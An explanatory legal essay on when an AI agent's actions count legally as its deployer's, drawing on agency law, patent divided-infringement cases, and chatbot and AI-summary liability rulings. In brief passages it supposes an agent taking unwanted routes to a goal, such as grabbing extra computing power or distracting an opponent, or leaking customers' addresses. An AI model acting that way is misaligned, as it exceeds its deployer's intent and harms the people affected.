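# When an autonomous agent's actions legally count as its deployer's actions

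## What attribution means and who the parties are

In law, attribution means treating one actor's act as another's. Companies could not function without it, since they can sign contracts and deliver parcels only through people. Courts have therefore had to work out when an act by an employee, a contractor or a customer counts as the act of the business. They now face the same problem with AI agents. An AI agent is software that plans and takes steps towards a goal someone gives it, using tools such as browsers, accounts and payment systems. Its deployer is the person or company that puts it to work for their own purposes.

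*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a business owner who has software write and publish posts about a new product. Sales go up, so the owner has the software handle sales too. It then sells the product for half its value. If the buyer tries to hold the business to that price, the question is whether the business made the sale, even though no person there chose the price.

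### Whose act, whether wrongful, and who pays

Attribution is the question of whether the sale is the business's act. Whether the act is wrongful and who ends up paying are separate questions. If the sale counts as the business's own, the business has made a bad bargain but committed no wrong, because selling cheaply isn't wrongful. It bears the loss unless its contract with the software supplier shifts it. If one of the posts used a rival's photograph without permission, the attribution question is the same, but the act infringes a copyright. The business may have to pay the rival first and then try to recover the money from its supplier.

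An act can be attributed to a deployer without being wrongful, because many wrongs also require a particular state of mind. Fraud, for instance, generally requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. A court could attribute an AI agent's false statement to the deployer and still find no fraud if no person at the deployer had either state of mind.

A deployer can become responsible in more than one way, and the injured person has to prove different things for each. If a shop owner uses a mailing program to send customers a newsletter that libels a competitor, the owner has published the libel and is responsible for their own act. Nobody would consider the program a second publisher. If the shop's delivery driver runs a red light while making deliveries and injures a cyclist, the driver has committed a tort (a civil wrong, such as careless injury), and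 the shop is liable too, however carefully it chose and trained the driver. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, which means liability for another's wrong without fault of one's own. In its most common form, as Geistfeld (2024) describes it, an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment, roughly the range of conduct that belongs to the job. If the owner lends the van to a friend who is plainly drunk, the shop is liable for its own carelessness in lending it, even though the friend is not an employee. A deployer that has seen its AI agent send customers' addresses to strangers and leaves it running also risks liability for its own carelessness.

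Vicarious liability can make a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) liable for the agent's torts. As Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) explains, people who commit torts while acting for someone else remain personally liable for them, even when the principal has to pay too. If a shop's driver wrongfully injures a cyclist, for example, the cyclist can sue both the driver and the shop. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), however, AI is property under current law, bears no duties and so incurs no direct liability. Anyone injured by an AI agent must therefore find a person to sue, and a claim of vicarious liability lacks its usual starting point, a wrong committed by someone else.

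### From a goal to an action

The half-price sale is harder than the newsletter because the owner never chose the act in dispute. This gap between instruction and act comes from how AI agents work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an agent as a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, connected to outside resources for planning, memory and tool use. In one of its examples, a person asks an agent to arrange an overseas holiday, and the agent breaks that goal into smaller tasks, which are to research destinations, judge them against the person's preferences and budget, plan an itinerary, book flights and rooms, and arrange a visa. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that the software sets for itself and that no person specified.

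To carry out a task, the agent makes tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as a search query, a lookup in a company's data or a payment with the user's credentials. Some agents operate a web browser directly. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled much as a person would. The model receives the result of each call, stores the information needed for the task and revises the plan. If a cheap flight is gone, for example, the agent may pick another date, then another hotel, and perhaps another destination. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or a limit, or a person stops it.

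*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) contrasts an ordinary chatbot, which can draw up an itinerary, with an agentic system, which also makes the bookings and checks that they do not clash with other plans. The paper quotes a working definition from the framework for agentic AI that Singapore released in January 2026. According to the framework, there is no consensus on what an agent is, but agents commonly plan and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that the user defines. This matters for attribution because the user may define nothing except the goal.

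People can intervene at several points in this cycle, but the technology doesn't require them to. Before the run, someone writes the goal and someone decides which accounts, tools and spending limits the agent gets. Once there is a plan, a person can approve or change it. The software can pause for permission before particular actions, such as payments, or continue with or without someone watching. Afterwards, a person can read the log and cancel whatever is still reversible. AutoGPT, a prominent early agent, required the user's consent for certain actions, but Kolt notes that its developers intended to relax that requirement gradually. AutoGPT could also start subagents to help with a task.

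A deployer can skip the later checks but not the earliest ones, because an agent with no goal and no access does nothing useful. Even a deployer that never looks at the agent again has therefore usually made at least two decisions that led to whatever followed. Those decisions may specify very little. Kolt uses an instruction from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction leaves open whether every platform is acceptable, when the agent should come back for consent, and whether it may pass work on to other agents. The agent will settle these points one way or another during the task, and a court may later have to decide whose choices they were.

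### Deployer, developer and user

The developer builds the model, or the agent product that runs on it. The deployer puts that product into use, and the user is whoever types the requests. Someone who asks a commercial assistant to book a holiday is both user and deployer. When a shop installs an agent to answer its customers, the shop is the deployer and the customers are users, whose messages may lead the agent to act in ways neither the shop nor the developer foresaw. A company can also deploy what it has developed. Desai and Riedl mention an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office.

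The roles matter because different facts connect each party to the act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which mainly covers Indian law, discusses a government department that uses an agent to deal with citizens. The department configured the agent, gave it credentials and held it out as acting for the department. A developer that merely sold the product did none of this for the department, although it shaped how the model behaves for every customer.

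The word "agent" has caused confusion since long before computers. Kolt quotes Lord Herschell, an English judge, complaining in 1897 that no word is more commonly and constantly abused. Engineers use it for software that pursues goals, but in law an agent is a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. The principal indicates that it wants the agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees. A travel agent who agrees to book a holiday can be a legal agent in this sense, but software that books the same holiday cannot, because it is not a person and has no legal capacity to consent. Kleinberger (2011) likewise says that a human being or an organisation can be an agent but a computer program cannot, even when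 it serves as an intermediary.

### Why agency law and patent law need attribution tests

People do much of their business through others, and agency law exists to make that possible. A principal who sends someone to buy a horse wants the purchase to count as the principal's own, and so does the seller when payment is due. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the doctrine lets principals act through agents and stops them from using agents to escape the consequences of their choices.

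The problem also arises in patent law. A patent contains numbered claims, which define what others may not do without permission. Some claims cover a thing, while a method claim covers a series of steps. In *BMC Resources, Inc. v. Paymentech, L.P.* (2007), decided by the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, one of the claims covered a method of paying bills by telephone. In outline, the first steps were to prompt the caller for a card number and an amount, access the card's payment network, and have the network determine whether the account held enough money. If it did, the remaining steps were to charge the card account, credit the account on which the bill was due, and store the details in a transaction file.

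Anyone who carries out all but one of these steps does not directly infringe the claim. The US Supreme Court restated that rule in 2014 in *Limelight Networks, Inc. v. Akamai Technologies, Inc.*, as quoted on the Fed Circuit Blog's page on the case. Direct infringement carries strict liability, so the patent owner need not show intent or carelessness, and the infringer's knowledge is irrelevant, according to the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. A deployer that has never heard of a patent can therefore infringe it if its AI agent, looking for a quick way to collect a debt, happens on the patented sequence and every step counts as the deployer's. Because the deployer's state of mind is irrelevant, much of the dispute is about whose acts the steps were.

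No single business would ordinarily perform the whole telephone method. One company prompts the caller, a debit network passes the request along and a bank moves the money; the Federal Circuit counted four parties in BMC's claim. If only a company's own performance counted, it could use the whole invention and avoid liability by contracting out a single step. The court thought it unfair for the "mastermind" to escape liability this way. Yet a rule that made every contributor liable would expose a bank that had only approved a payment, without any proof that it knew of the patent. The court settled on a middle course, restated in *Akamai Technologies, Inc. v. Limelight Networks, Inc.* (2015), which requires that one entity performed every step or that the steps of others are attributable to it, for instance because it directed or controlled their performance.

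The judges in *Akamai* took this standard from the law of vicarious liability, but acknowledged in a footnote that the two are not quite alike. An employer is liable for the delivery driver's collision, which is a wrong in itself. In a patent case, the court attributes the performance of a step, and a step such as a bank's approval of a payment is usually lawful. Direct infringement occurs only when all the steps are attributable to one entity.

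### When there is no other person

All of these tests attribute one person's act to another. Software is not a person, so a court needs them only if a person other than the deployer has acted.

Suppose a shop's AI agent performs every step of a patented payment method on systems the shop runs. The shop is the only legal person involved, and under the rule that software is an instrument of whoever uses it, the shop has performed the method. The patent owner does not need to show that the shop directed or controlled the agent. If a bank performs one of the steps, a second person is involved, and the patent owner must show why the bank's step should count as the shop's. The number of persons does not depend on how many pieces of software are running. The agent can start ten subagents on the shop's own systems without involving anyone else, but a single request to a service that another company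 operates may involve a second person.

Some scholars doubt that the law can divide things so cleanly. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) discusses a hiring agent that develops discriminatory patterns as it adapts. The paper argues that vicarious liability does not fit because AI can be neither an employee nor a legal agent, and that an employer without enough control over the software may escape liability. *Operational Agency* similarly objects that tort law assumes either a low-autonomy tool under a person's control or a high-autonomy person with their own legal status.

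If software cannot be an employee, the injured applicant loses only the vicarious liability claim and can still rely on the employer's own act or carelessness. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* itself acknowledges that anti-discrimination law makes employers liable for using screening tools with a discriminatory effect, even tools that a vendor built. Cases that require fault are harder, because an act can be the deployer's own even if no careful deployer would have foreseen it.

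Courts elsewhere would start from much the same premise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that a court would treat an AI agent as its deployer's instrument and hold the deployer bound. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose statements do not bind the courts, began its draft statement on AI harms from the premise that AI has no legal personality, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The taskforce's final text, *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, was published in July 2026 and covers only harms that nobody caused deliberately. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the taskforce concluded that contract, negligence and professional duty can generally deal with those harms, but left open how liability works when AI agents act autonomously across multi-step tasks.

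## When software counts as the deployer's own tool

According to a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, quoted by Kolt, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Only a person can be either, and the Restatement defines a person as an individual, an organisation, a government, or any other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe duties. It treats software as an instrumentality, a thing through which its user acts.

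In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, the reporter responsible for drafting the Restatement, classes a program with typewriters, calculators and fax machines. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, she writes, the user is in the same position as someone whose fax machine has sent an order twice. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for harm an employee does while on a "frolic", the old legal word for pursuing one's own business. According to DeMott, the user of a malfunctioning program has no equivalent defence.

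The Restatement also has an illustration about a dog. As *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, an article in the *Duke Law & Technology Review*, recounts it, the owner has trained the dog to fetch beer from a liquor store, where the storekeeper keeps a running tab for the owner. The dog, like a program, is not a legal agent.

Legislation on electronic contracts takes the same approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that almost every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program or other automated means that can start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual". But the official commentary, as DeMott reports, calls such a program a machine and the tool of the person who uses it. The definition plainly covers unsupervised software, so a deployer can't argue that the rule assumes human supervision.

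Under this tool rule, the software's steps count as the user's own, so a patent owner only has to prove that the steps took place and that the deployer was using the software. The "user" here is usually the business that runs the software for its own purposes, even when a customer types the questions.

Company law may offer a way around the rule. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* describes a scheme, devised by the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which someone forms a limited liability company, writes into its operating agreement that the company will act as a piece of software determines, and then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. The software still isn't a legal person, but the company arguably is, so a court could assign the act to the company instead of the deployer. The scheme depends on each state's company statute, which the legislature can amend. A deployer that runs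 an agent on its own account creates no separate company to which a court could assign the act.

### SiRF and the GPS chips

The Federal Circuit reached a similar result in patent law, without relying on the Restatement, in *SiRF Technology, Inc. v. International Trade Commission* (2010). To work out its position, a GPS receiver needs to know where the satellites are and how they are moving. The satellites broadcast this information, called ephemeris data, but a receiver with a poor signal may not pick it up. The company Global Locate had patented ways of collecting the data somewhere with a clear view of the sky and sending it to the receiver over a network.

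One of its method claims had three steps: receiving the ephemeris data at one location, communicating it to a mobile receiver at another, and using it at the receiver to process satellite signals. This made the receiver better at picking up weak signals. A claim in a second patent ended similarly, with the receiver converting the received data into a format it could use.

SiRF made GPS chips and the software embedded in them. Once a day, its server downloaded satellite data from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, predicted the satellites' future orbits and wrote the predictions into files. SiRF's customers, which built the chips into navigation devices and phones, passed the files on through their own servers. The device's owner then had to connect it to the internet, switch on the feature and choose automatic or manual updates. After that, the chip used the files automatically.

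SiRF argued that its customers and the device owners had performed some of the steps, and that it didn't control or direct them. The International Trade Commission, the US agency that can bar infringing imports, had found that SiRF controlled the device owners. The Federal Circuit upheld the Commission's decision without examining control, because the judges concluded that SiRF had performed every step itself.

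The judges based that view on the wording of the claims. The receiving step took place on SiRF's server. They held that the communicating step covered indirect as well as direct communication. SiRF started the transmission and had designed the service so that the files would reach devices containing its chips, the only devices on which the files worked. The files arrived only if a customer forwarded them and a device owner downloaded them, but the claim didn't mention forwarding or downloading. The judges compared this to a claim that includes placing a telephone call, a step the caller performs even though the telephone network has to route the call.

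The processing step was harder to attribute to SiRF, because it happened inside a device someone else owned. SiRF pointed out that nothing would happen until the owner switched the feature on. The judges answered that switching it on was not a step of the claim either. Once the receiver was ready, SiRF's chip and software performed the processing automatically.

The court concluded that only SiRF's actions were involved in the processing, although SiRF no longer had the device. Two facts supported this conclusion. SiRF had programmed the chips to use the data whenever it arrived, so its devices and software "dictate the performance" of the step, in the court's phrase. And neither the customers nor the owners could modify how the software used the files or how the chip functioned.

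Much depended on the wording of the claims. If Global Locate's lawyers had included a step in which "the user downloads the file", the owner would have performed that step and the court would have had to consider direction or control. The wording will matter as much to the deployer of an AI agent that makes payments. If the claim lists only "sending a payment request", it makes no difference that a bank must then approve the request.

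### Selling a device that someone else runs

In December 2014, the Federal Circuit rejected a broad reading of *SiRF* in *Ericsson, Inc. v. D-Link Systems, Inc.* Under that reading, the seller of almost any programmed device would directly infringe whenever a buyer's device carried out a patented method. D-Link sold networking products that could perform an entire patented method. The court held that *SiRF* did not apply because every step took place on the end product, "which is controlled by a third party", and D-Link's own equipment performed none of them. It added that it had never found direct infringement of a method claim merely because a company sold a product that performs the whole method.

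The ruling came in time to help the magistrate judge in *Adaptix, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.*, in the Northern District of California, who wrote that he had been struggling to reconcile *SiRF* with an earlier decision. Adaptix's patents covered a way for a mobile phone and a base station to settle which narrow frequency bands the phone should use. The phone measures interference on the available bands, picks some candidates, reports them to the base station and receives an allocation. Under one of the claims, it then sends an updated report and receives a new allocation. Every claimed step required the phone to act.

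Adaptix sued Apple, HTC, Verizon and AT&T for selling phones that did this automatically. Suppliers had programmed the phones' processor chips, and nobody could reprogram them afterwards. A phone's owner therefore had no more control over the reports than the owner of a SiRF device had over the processing. Adaptix still lost, because the judge read *Ericsson* as requiring a seller to perform at least one step itself, and there was no evidence that anyone acting for the four companies had used a phone to perform one. On this reading, software that the buyer can't change makes the seller a direct infringer only if the seller also performs another part of the method, as SiRF did with its server.

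Adaptix had a second argument against Verizon. Verizon's network sent the phone a request, and the phone automatically sent back a report, so Verizon, it said, controlled the reporting. The Northern District of California rejected this too, and cited three other district courts that had turned down similar theories:

- In *Ultratec v. Sorenson* (2014), a Wisconsin court held that merely initiating a service that automatically performs certain claimed steps does not amount to direction and control.
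- In *Deep9 v. Barnes & Noble* (2012), a Washington court considered e-readers that downloaded and updated material when connected to the bookseller's servers. The patent owner had alleged nothing to show that the bookseller controlled a reader's choice to connect.
- In *Global Patent Holdings v. Panthers BRHC* (2008), a Florida court dealt with a website that sent a small program to each visitor's computer to start the claimed process. The court found no control, because nothing bound the visitors by contract to visit the site.

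All of these rulings came before the Federal Circuit widened the control test in *Akamai* in 2015, so the Florida court's search for a contractual duty would carry less weight today. But the wider test has not turned another person's machine into the deployer's tool. An AI agent that clicks "pay" on a website only starts an automatic process on equipment the bank runs, and the approval remains the bank's step unless the patent owner can satisfy an attribution test.

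A deployer usually cannot rely on *Ericsson* for steps performed on its own systems, because the deployer controls the product. A developer is closer to D-Link if its software runs entirely on the deployer's machines, and closer to SiRF if its own servers perform some of the steps.

### Whether anyone dictates what an AI agent does

SiRF's engineers had settled what the chip would do with a file before anyone bought a device, but no one settles an AI agent's steps in advance. Desai and Riedl describe agents built on language models as open-ended, with no apparent limit to the actions they can generate, and explain why nobody can fully specify what such an agent should do. If a chess program can perceive only the board and move only the pieces, its programmer can state the objective exactly and test the program until it plays properly. A program that can act beyond the board might pursue its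 given objective of winning by distracting its opponent or taking extra computing power, methods the programmer never wanted.

An agent collecting a debt may happen on a patented sequence of steps. The deployer wrote the goal and the developer trained the model, but neither wrote the sequence, so nobody dictated it in the ordinary sense of the word.

Nobody else could change how the software in *SiRF* behaved, and that is not true of an autonomous agent either. An agent's next step depends on the web pages it reads and the messages customers send it, and the developer may replace the underlying model while the agent is in service. A defendant could also point to the commentary on electronic transactions. As DeMott summarises it, a program is a tool even though it can act without further human intervention "within the limits of its programming". Those limits are hard to identify for a model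 whose behaviour comes largely from training on data.

*Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* bases its theory on this difference, distinguishing automated systems, which handle a structured task, from autonomous ones, which cope with situations nobody anticipated. The beer-fetching dog, with its fixed route and its tab, belongs with the automated systems. The article argues that agency law should recognise autonomous systems as persons. Kolt mentions the more modest possibility of treating agency as a spectrum, so that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. Neither proposal is current law, and neither would necessarily help a deployer, since principals are often bound by what their legal agents do.

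The better reply to the argument about "dictates" is that direct infringement depends on who performed a step, not on whether they foresaw it. SiRF could not have known which owner would switch on which device, or where, and the judges didn't ask whether it had. They used the word "dictate" to decide whether SiRF, its customers or the device owners performed a step that took place in a device SiRF didn't own. When an agent works on the deployer's own systems and under the deployer's credentials, there is usually no other candidate, so if the deployer didn't perform the step, nobody performed a step that plainly happened.

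When independent companies each perform some of the steps of a method claim, there may be no direct infringer, but someone still performed every step. A finding that no one performed a step would be new, and it would give deployers a reason to prefer software whose choices they couldn't predict. It would also fit badly with strict liability for direct infringement.

This reply is strongest against a deployer that runs the agent itself. It is weaker against a company in SiRF's position, whose software runs on equipment that others own and takes its goals from them. If a device owner tells an agent what to achieve and the agent works out how, the owner contributes far more than a SiRF device owner did by switching on a feature. The developer then has a fairly strong argument that it no longer dictates the steps. For harm outside patent law, a California statute goes further and bars the defence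 that an AI acted autonomously.

### Chatbots and search summaries

Courts outside patent law have had to address the autonomy argument directly, mostly in disputes over what software told the public. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline was liable for bad advice its customer-service chatbot gave a passenger. Desai and Riedl cite the case as a real example of software promising a price the business did not want to offer.

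DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) discusses that decision alongside one from Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which rejected the defence that a chatbot is a third party. The defendant was a beauty clinic run by two doctors known publicly as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". When asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the clinic's chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had the qualification. A consumer association sued to stop the claims.

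The clinic argued much as a deployer of an AI agent would. It said that an outside firm had built the chatbot, and that the chatbot worked autonomously using statistical probabilities, so no human had decided on any particular answer. The judges were willing to assume that the clinic had no part in the individual answers, but held that the answers were still the clinic's own commercial conduct, because it had decided to use the chatbot and could set the limits within which it worked. The clinic had shown this control after the complaint, when it had the chatbot reprogrammed with a new instruction and a keyword filter, and the false answers stopped. The judges left open whether they would decide differently if a user had provoked the false answer with a slanted question.

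Sixteen days later, on 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on the summaries that Google's AI places above its search results. The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerned two related publishing companies. When someone searched for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's own autocomplete suggested, an AI summary appeared. According to the summary, there were indeed signs of fraud, and the business lured customers into subscription traps and was connected with other, disreputable companies. None of the pages linked in the summary made that connection.

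Google argued that it had only displayed information from other people's websites. German law treats a search engine that lists links as an indirect contributor to any harm, so it has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. But the Munich judges held Google directly responsible, because its AI had evaluated the sources, arranged the material under its own headings and produced statements that appeared in none of them. Google had also introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* calls this "authorship rather than retrieval".

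Google also said that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the summary read as a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. They were also concerned that the publishers might have nobody to sue. The owners of the linked websites had never made the false statements, so the publishers could not have stopped the statements by suing them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, there might have been nobody answerable for a false statement that took some checking to expose. This concern is similar to the objection to saying that nobody performs an AI agent's step.

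The Munich ruling has limits as a precedent. It is a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance, the LG München I, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. German law does not require fault for this kind of injunction, so the ruling does not establish that Google would owe damages. The judges also considered whether Google's duty to check a summary might begin only when someone complains, but they did not need to decide because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form.

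The judges could rely on Google's influence over the algorithms because Google had built the system, but a shop that rents a model from a developer has no such influence. The Hamm ruling is more useful for deployers because the clinic was held responsible for a chatbot it had bought from someone else. That ruling is not settled either, since the Hamm judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno also cites September 2025 rulings from Frankfurt, under competition law, and Hamburg, under personality rights, and sees the German courts converging. The Canadian case and the rulings from Hamm and Munich all concerned statements that a company's software made to the public through the company's own service. They are good evidence that courts will not treat software as separate from the business that runs it, but weaker evidence about an agent that takes twenty steps across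 other people's websites.

### Copying by machine

US copyright law is the main exception to this pattern. Like patent infringement, direct copyright infringement requires no knowledge or intent, but many courts also require "volitional conduct", meaning that the defendant itself must have done something to cause the particular copy. The requirement goes back to *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which a critic of Scientology posted church writings to an online discussion group. The computers of Netcom, an internet access provider, copied the posts automatically, as they copied everything else. The judge held that Netcom had not directly infringed, because someone else had merely used its system to make the copies.

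*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) took the idea further. A cable company planned a service that let customers record programmes on the company's servers. The company owned and housed the machines and chose the channels, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy. The judges distinguished asking a human employee to make a copy from commanding a system that automatically obeys. Because the system, unlike the employee, exercises no volition, they treated the person who gave the command as the one who made the copy.

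The copying was not the company's act, even though the company owned the machine. This is easier to reconcile with the tool rule when the machine is seen as the customer's tool at that moment, because the customer was using it to record a programme they had picked. A shop can make the same argument if its AI agent reproduces a photograph because a customer asked for that specific photograph.

The argument is much weaker when no customer chose the photograph. Suppose the shop tells its agent to advertise a new product, and the agent finds a rival's picture and posts it. It may not help the shop that nobody there chose to copy the picture. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained that "volition" in copyright law refers to proximate causation, meaning a sufficiently close causal link, rather than an act of choosing. Two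 years later, in *VHT v. Zillow*, the same court said that a website operator may meet the requirement by selecting the material or instigating the copying. Here the shop set the agent to work and its software selected the picture, and no outsider requested the copy. A court could still find the link too remote if the shop had asked for something quite different, and a deployer has more room to argue that point under copyright law than under patent law.

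## Direction or control in divided patent infringement

Suppose a patent covers a four-step method of making a photo album: marking the best pictures, sorting them by date, laying out the pages and printing them. A printing company performs the last three steps, but its customers mark the pictures themselves. Together they perform every step, but neither the company nor any customer performs all four, so nobody directly infringes the patent unless the customer's step counts as the company's.

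Divided infringement arises mostly with method claims. The Federal Circuit explained in 2012 that when a claim covers a product, whoever installs the final part completes the invention and directly infringes. Companies can divide the steps of a method between them, however, and sometimes that is the natural way to carry it out.

The patent statute imposes liability on "whoever" makes, uses or sells a patented invention without permission. *Divided Direct Infringement by Multiple Entities*, a chapter of a patent treatise, describes *BMC* as a dispute over who counts as "whoever". Under the single-entity rule, one person or company must be responsible for every step. The Federal Circuit has kept this rule for direct infringement since 2007, but has changed its position on when a company is responsible for a step someone else performs.

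### BMC and Muniauction

When BMC sued the payment processor Paymentech over the telephone payment method, the Federal Circuit required proof that Paymentech had directed or controlled whoever performed the remaining steps. BMC had argued for a looser test, based on a 2006 case about printing single copies of books. In that case, the court had approved a jury instruction that made everyone whose "participation and combined action(s)" produced an infringement jointly liable, so BMC argued that it needed to show only some such connection between Paymentech, the debit networks and the banks. The court replied that it had approved the instruction without analysing the issue.

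BMC did not have that proof. Paymentech sent the debit networks a card number, a name and an amount, but BMC had no evidence that Paymentech told the networks what to do with them, or even that Paymentech had a contract with the banks.

The judges were reluctant to relax the test because patent law already has a separate doctrine, induced infringement, for holding someone liable for encouraging another to infringe. Inducement requires specific intent, while direct infringement requires none. If patent owners could combine the acts of independent companies to establish direct infringement, they would rarely need to prove intent. The judges also thought BMC had caused its own problem by writing a claim that took four parties to perform, when it could have written each step as something that a single party supplies or receives. They accepted that some companies might avoid infringement through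 arm's-length agreements.

*Muniauction, Inc. v. Thomson Corp.* (2008) made the test stricter. The patent covered online auctions of financial instruments such as bonds. Bidders entered bids on their own computers, and Thomson's system performed most of the other steps. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the parties knew of each other and whether one taught or instructed the other. According to a digest of patent decisions by the law firm Klarquist, the Federal Circuit held that these questions were irrelevant. Thomson decided who could use its system and told bidders how to use it, but the bids were still the bidders' own acts. The patent owner had to identify a relationship in which the law would traditionally hold Thomson vicariously liable for what the bidders did.

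Access and instructions are the usual means by which an online business influences its customers. After *Muniauction*, neither was enough.

### Akamai's verdict and the attempt to use inducement

*Muniauction* came out in time for a court to overturn a large jury verdict that Akamai had won against Limelight. Both companies ran content delivery networks, which speed up websites by storing copies of pictures and videos on many servers. Akamai held an exclusive licence to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology patent. One claim in the patent had four steps: copy a page's pictures and other objects onto the network's servers, tag them so that requests for them go to the network, serve the page itself from the website owner's domain, and serve at least one of the objects from the network. Limelight's customers did the tagging and served their own pages. Under another claim, tagging was the only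 step that Limelight left to its customers.

Akamai sued in 2006, and the jury awarded it more than $40 million. The trial judge at first let the verdict stand, then overturned it because of *Muniauction*. A Federal Circuit panel agreed in 2010, holding that a customer's step counts as the company's only if the customer is the company's legal agent or owes it a contractual duty to perform the step. Under Limelight's contracts, customers had to tag whatever they wanted it to store, but the panel did not think this gave Limelight control over them. The customers had acted "principally for their own benefit and under their own control", a passage quoted in Limelight Networks' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2016), its request for a Supreme Court hearing.

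The Federal Circuit then reheard the case en banc, with all its available judges instead of the usual three. It combined the appeal with one about Epic, a company that licensed software through which patients could write to their doctors. Epic performed no step of the patented method. Patients started the exchange, and healthcare providers performed the remaining steps.

In 2012 the Federal Circuit decided both cases, by six votes to five, without changing the law of direct infringement. It held that a company can be liable for inducement if it knowingly induces others to perform the steps of a patented method, even if no single person has performed or is responsible for all of them. The majority kept direct infringement narrow because it is a strict liability wrong, and a broader rule could catch people who had no way of knowing that others were completing the method. The majority reasoned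 that inducement did not carry that risk because the defendant must know of the infringement.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in 2014, holding that a company can't induce an infringement that never happened and that a method patent gives its owner rights only in the complete set of steps. The justices imagined a defendant who pays someone to perform one step of a 12-step process when nobody performs the others. If inducement did not require direct infringement, a court would have no principled reason to excuse that defendant from liability.

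The justices acknowledged the worry that companies could now escape liability by dividing up the steps. They attributed the problem to *Muniauction*, assumed without deciding that *Muniauction* was correct, and told the Federal Circuit it could revisit direct infringement.

### Two answers in 2015

In May 2015, a three-judge panel reconsidered the case and kept the narrow test by two votes to one. Judge Linn's majority opinion recognised three relationships in which one party's step counts as another's: a principal and its legal agent, a contract, and a joint enterprise. Ropes & Gray's *Split Federal Circuit Panel Rules That Direct Infringement by Multiple Parties* (2015) explains that the contract had to go beyond an ordinary agreement between a seller and a customer, and Limelight's did not.

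Judge Moore, dissenting, would have abandoned the single-entity rule and made everyone who acts together under a common plan liable. According to Jones Day's *Divided Federal Circuit Panel Stands by the Single Entity Rule* (2015), the majority worried that this would make customers who performed one step merely by using a product as intended "significantly more vulnerable" to infringement claims. In the photo album example, a customer could be sued for marking pictures.

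The Federal Circuit, again en banc, vacated that decision three months later, in August, and reinstated the jury's verdict. All ten participating judges agreed, including the two who had formed the majority in May. They kept the single-entity rule, so the customers were still not infringers, but they greatly widened the circumstances in which a customer's step counts as the company's. The customers' tagging and page serving therefore counted as Limelight's, and the company faced an award that Ropes & Gray put at $45.5 million.

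### The framework

Under the 2015 decision, one company is responsible for another's steps if it directs or controls their performance, or if the two have formed a joint enterprise. There are three recognised ways to prove direction or control. The person who performed the step may have been the company's agent under ordinary agency law, or may have had a contract with the company to perform it. The third way is the conditioning test, which the company meets if it makes participation or some benefit depend on performing the step and also sets how or when the step is performed. This test was new, and Limelight was held liable under it.

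The contract route goes back to the concern in *BMC* about companies that contract out a step. If the printing company in the album example hires a freelancer to lay out the pages, the freelancer's work counts as the company's. It is harder to say when a contract with a customer has the same effect, because the customer may promise to perform a step or may only agree that the service won't work without it. The US government argued in a Supreme Court brief that Limelight's customers had only agreed to the second. Foley & Lardner's *After the Supreme Court's Limelight Decision, Attention May Shift to Contract Analysis* mentions *Digital Reg*, in which the court found a genuine factual dispute over whether the defendants' licence agreements gave them control over their customers. Since August 2015 a patent owner has had less need to settle such points, because a contract that imposes no duty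 can still be evidence under the conditioning test.

Joint enterprise is for partners, neither of whom is in charge. The patent owner must prove four elements, which the court took from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an older summary of US tort law:

1. an agreement among the members, which may be express or implied;
2. a common purpose that the group is to carry out;
3. a shared financial interest in that purpose;
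4. an equal right to a voice in directing the enterprise, which gives each member an equal right of control.

Once these are proved, each member is responsible for the steps of all the others. The court overruled part of a 2010 decision, *Golden Hour*, to allow this. In that case, two companies had formed what they called a strategic partnership, made their programs work together and sold them as a unit. They escaped liability because neither controlled the other. Today that lack of control would not be a complete defence, but the patent owner would still have to prove the fourth element. Many business partnerships would not meet it, because one company has the final say.

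### Why the jury decides, and why the list is open

Whether a company directed or controlled someone is a question of fact. In a jury trial the jury answers it, and the appeal judges ask only whether substantial evidence supports the answer, even if they would have answered differently. This mattered a great deal to Akamai because a jury had found direction or control years earlier. The Federal Circuit had to decide only whether a jury could reasonably have found that Limelight had enough influence over its customers.

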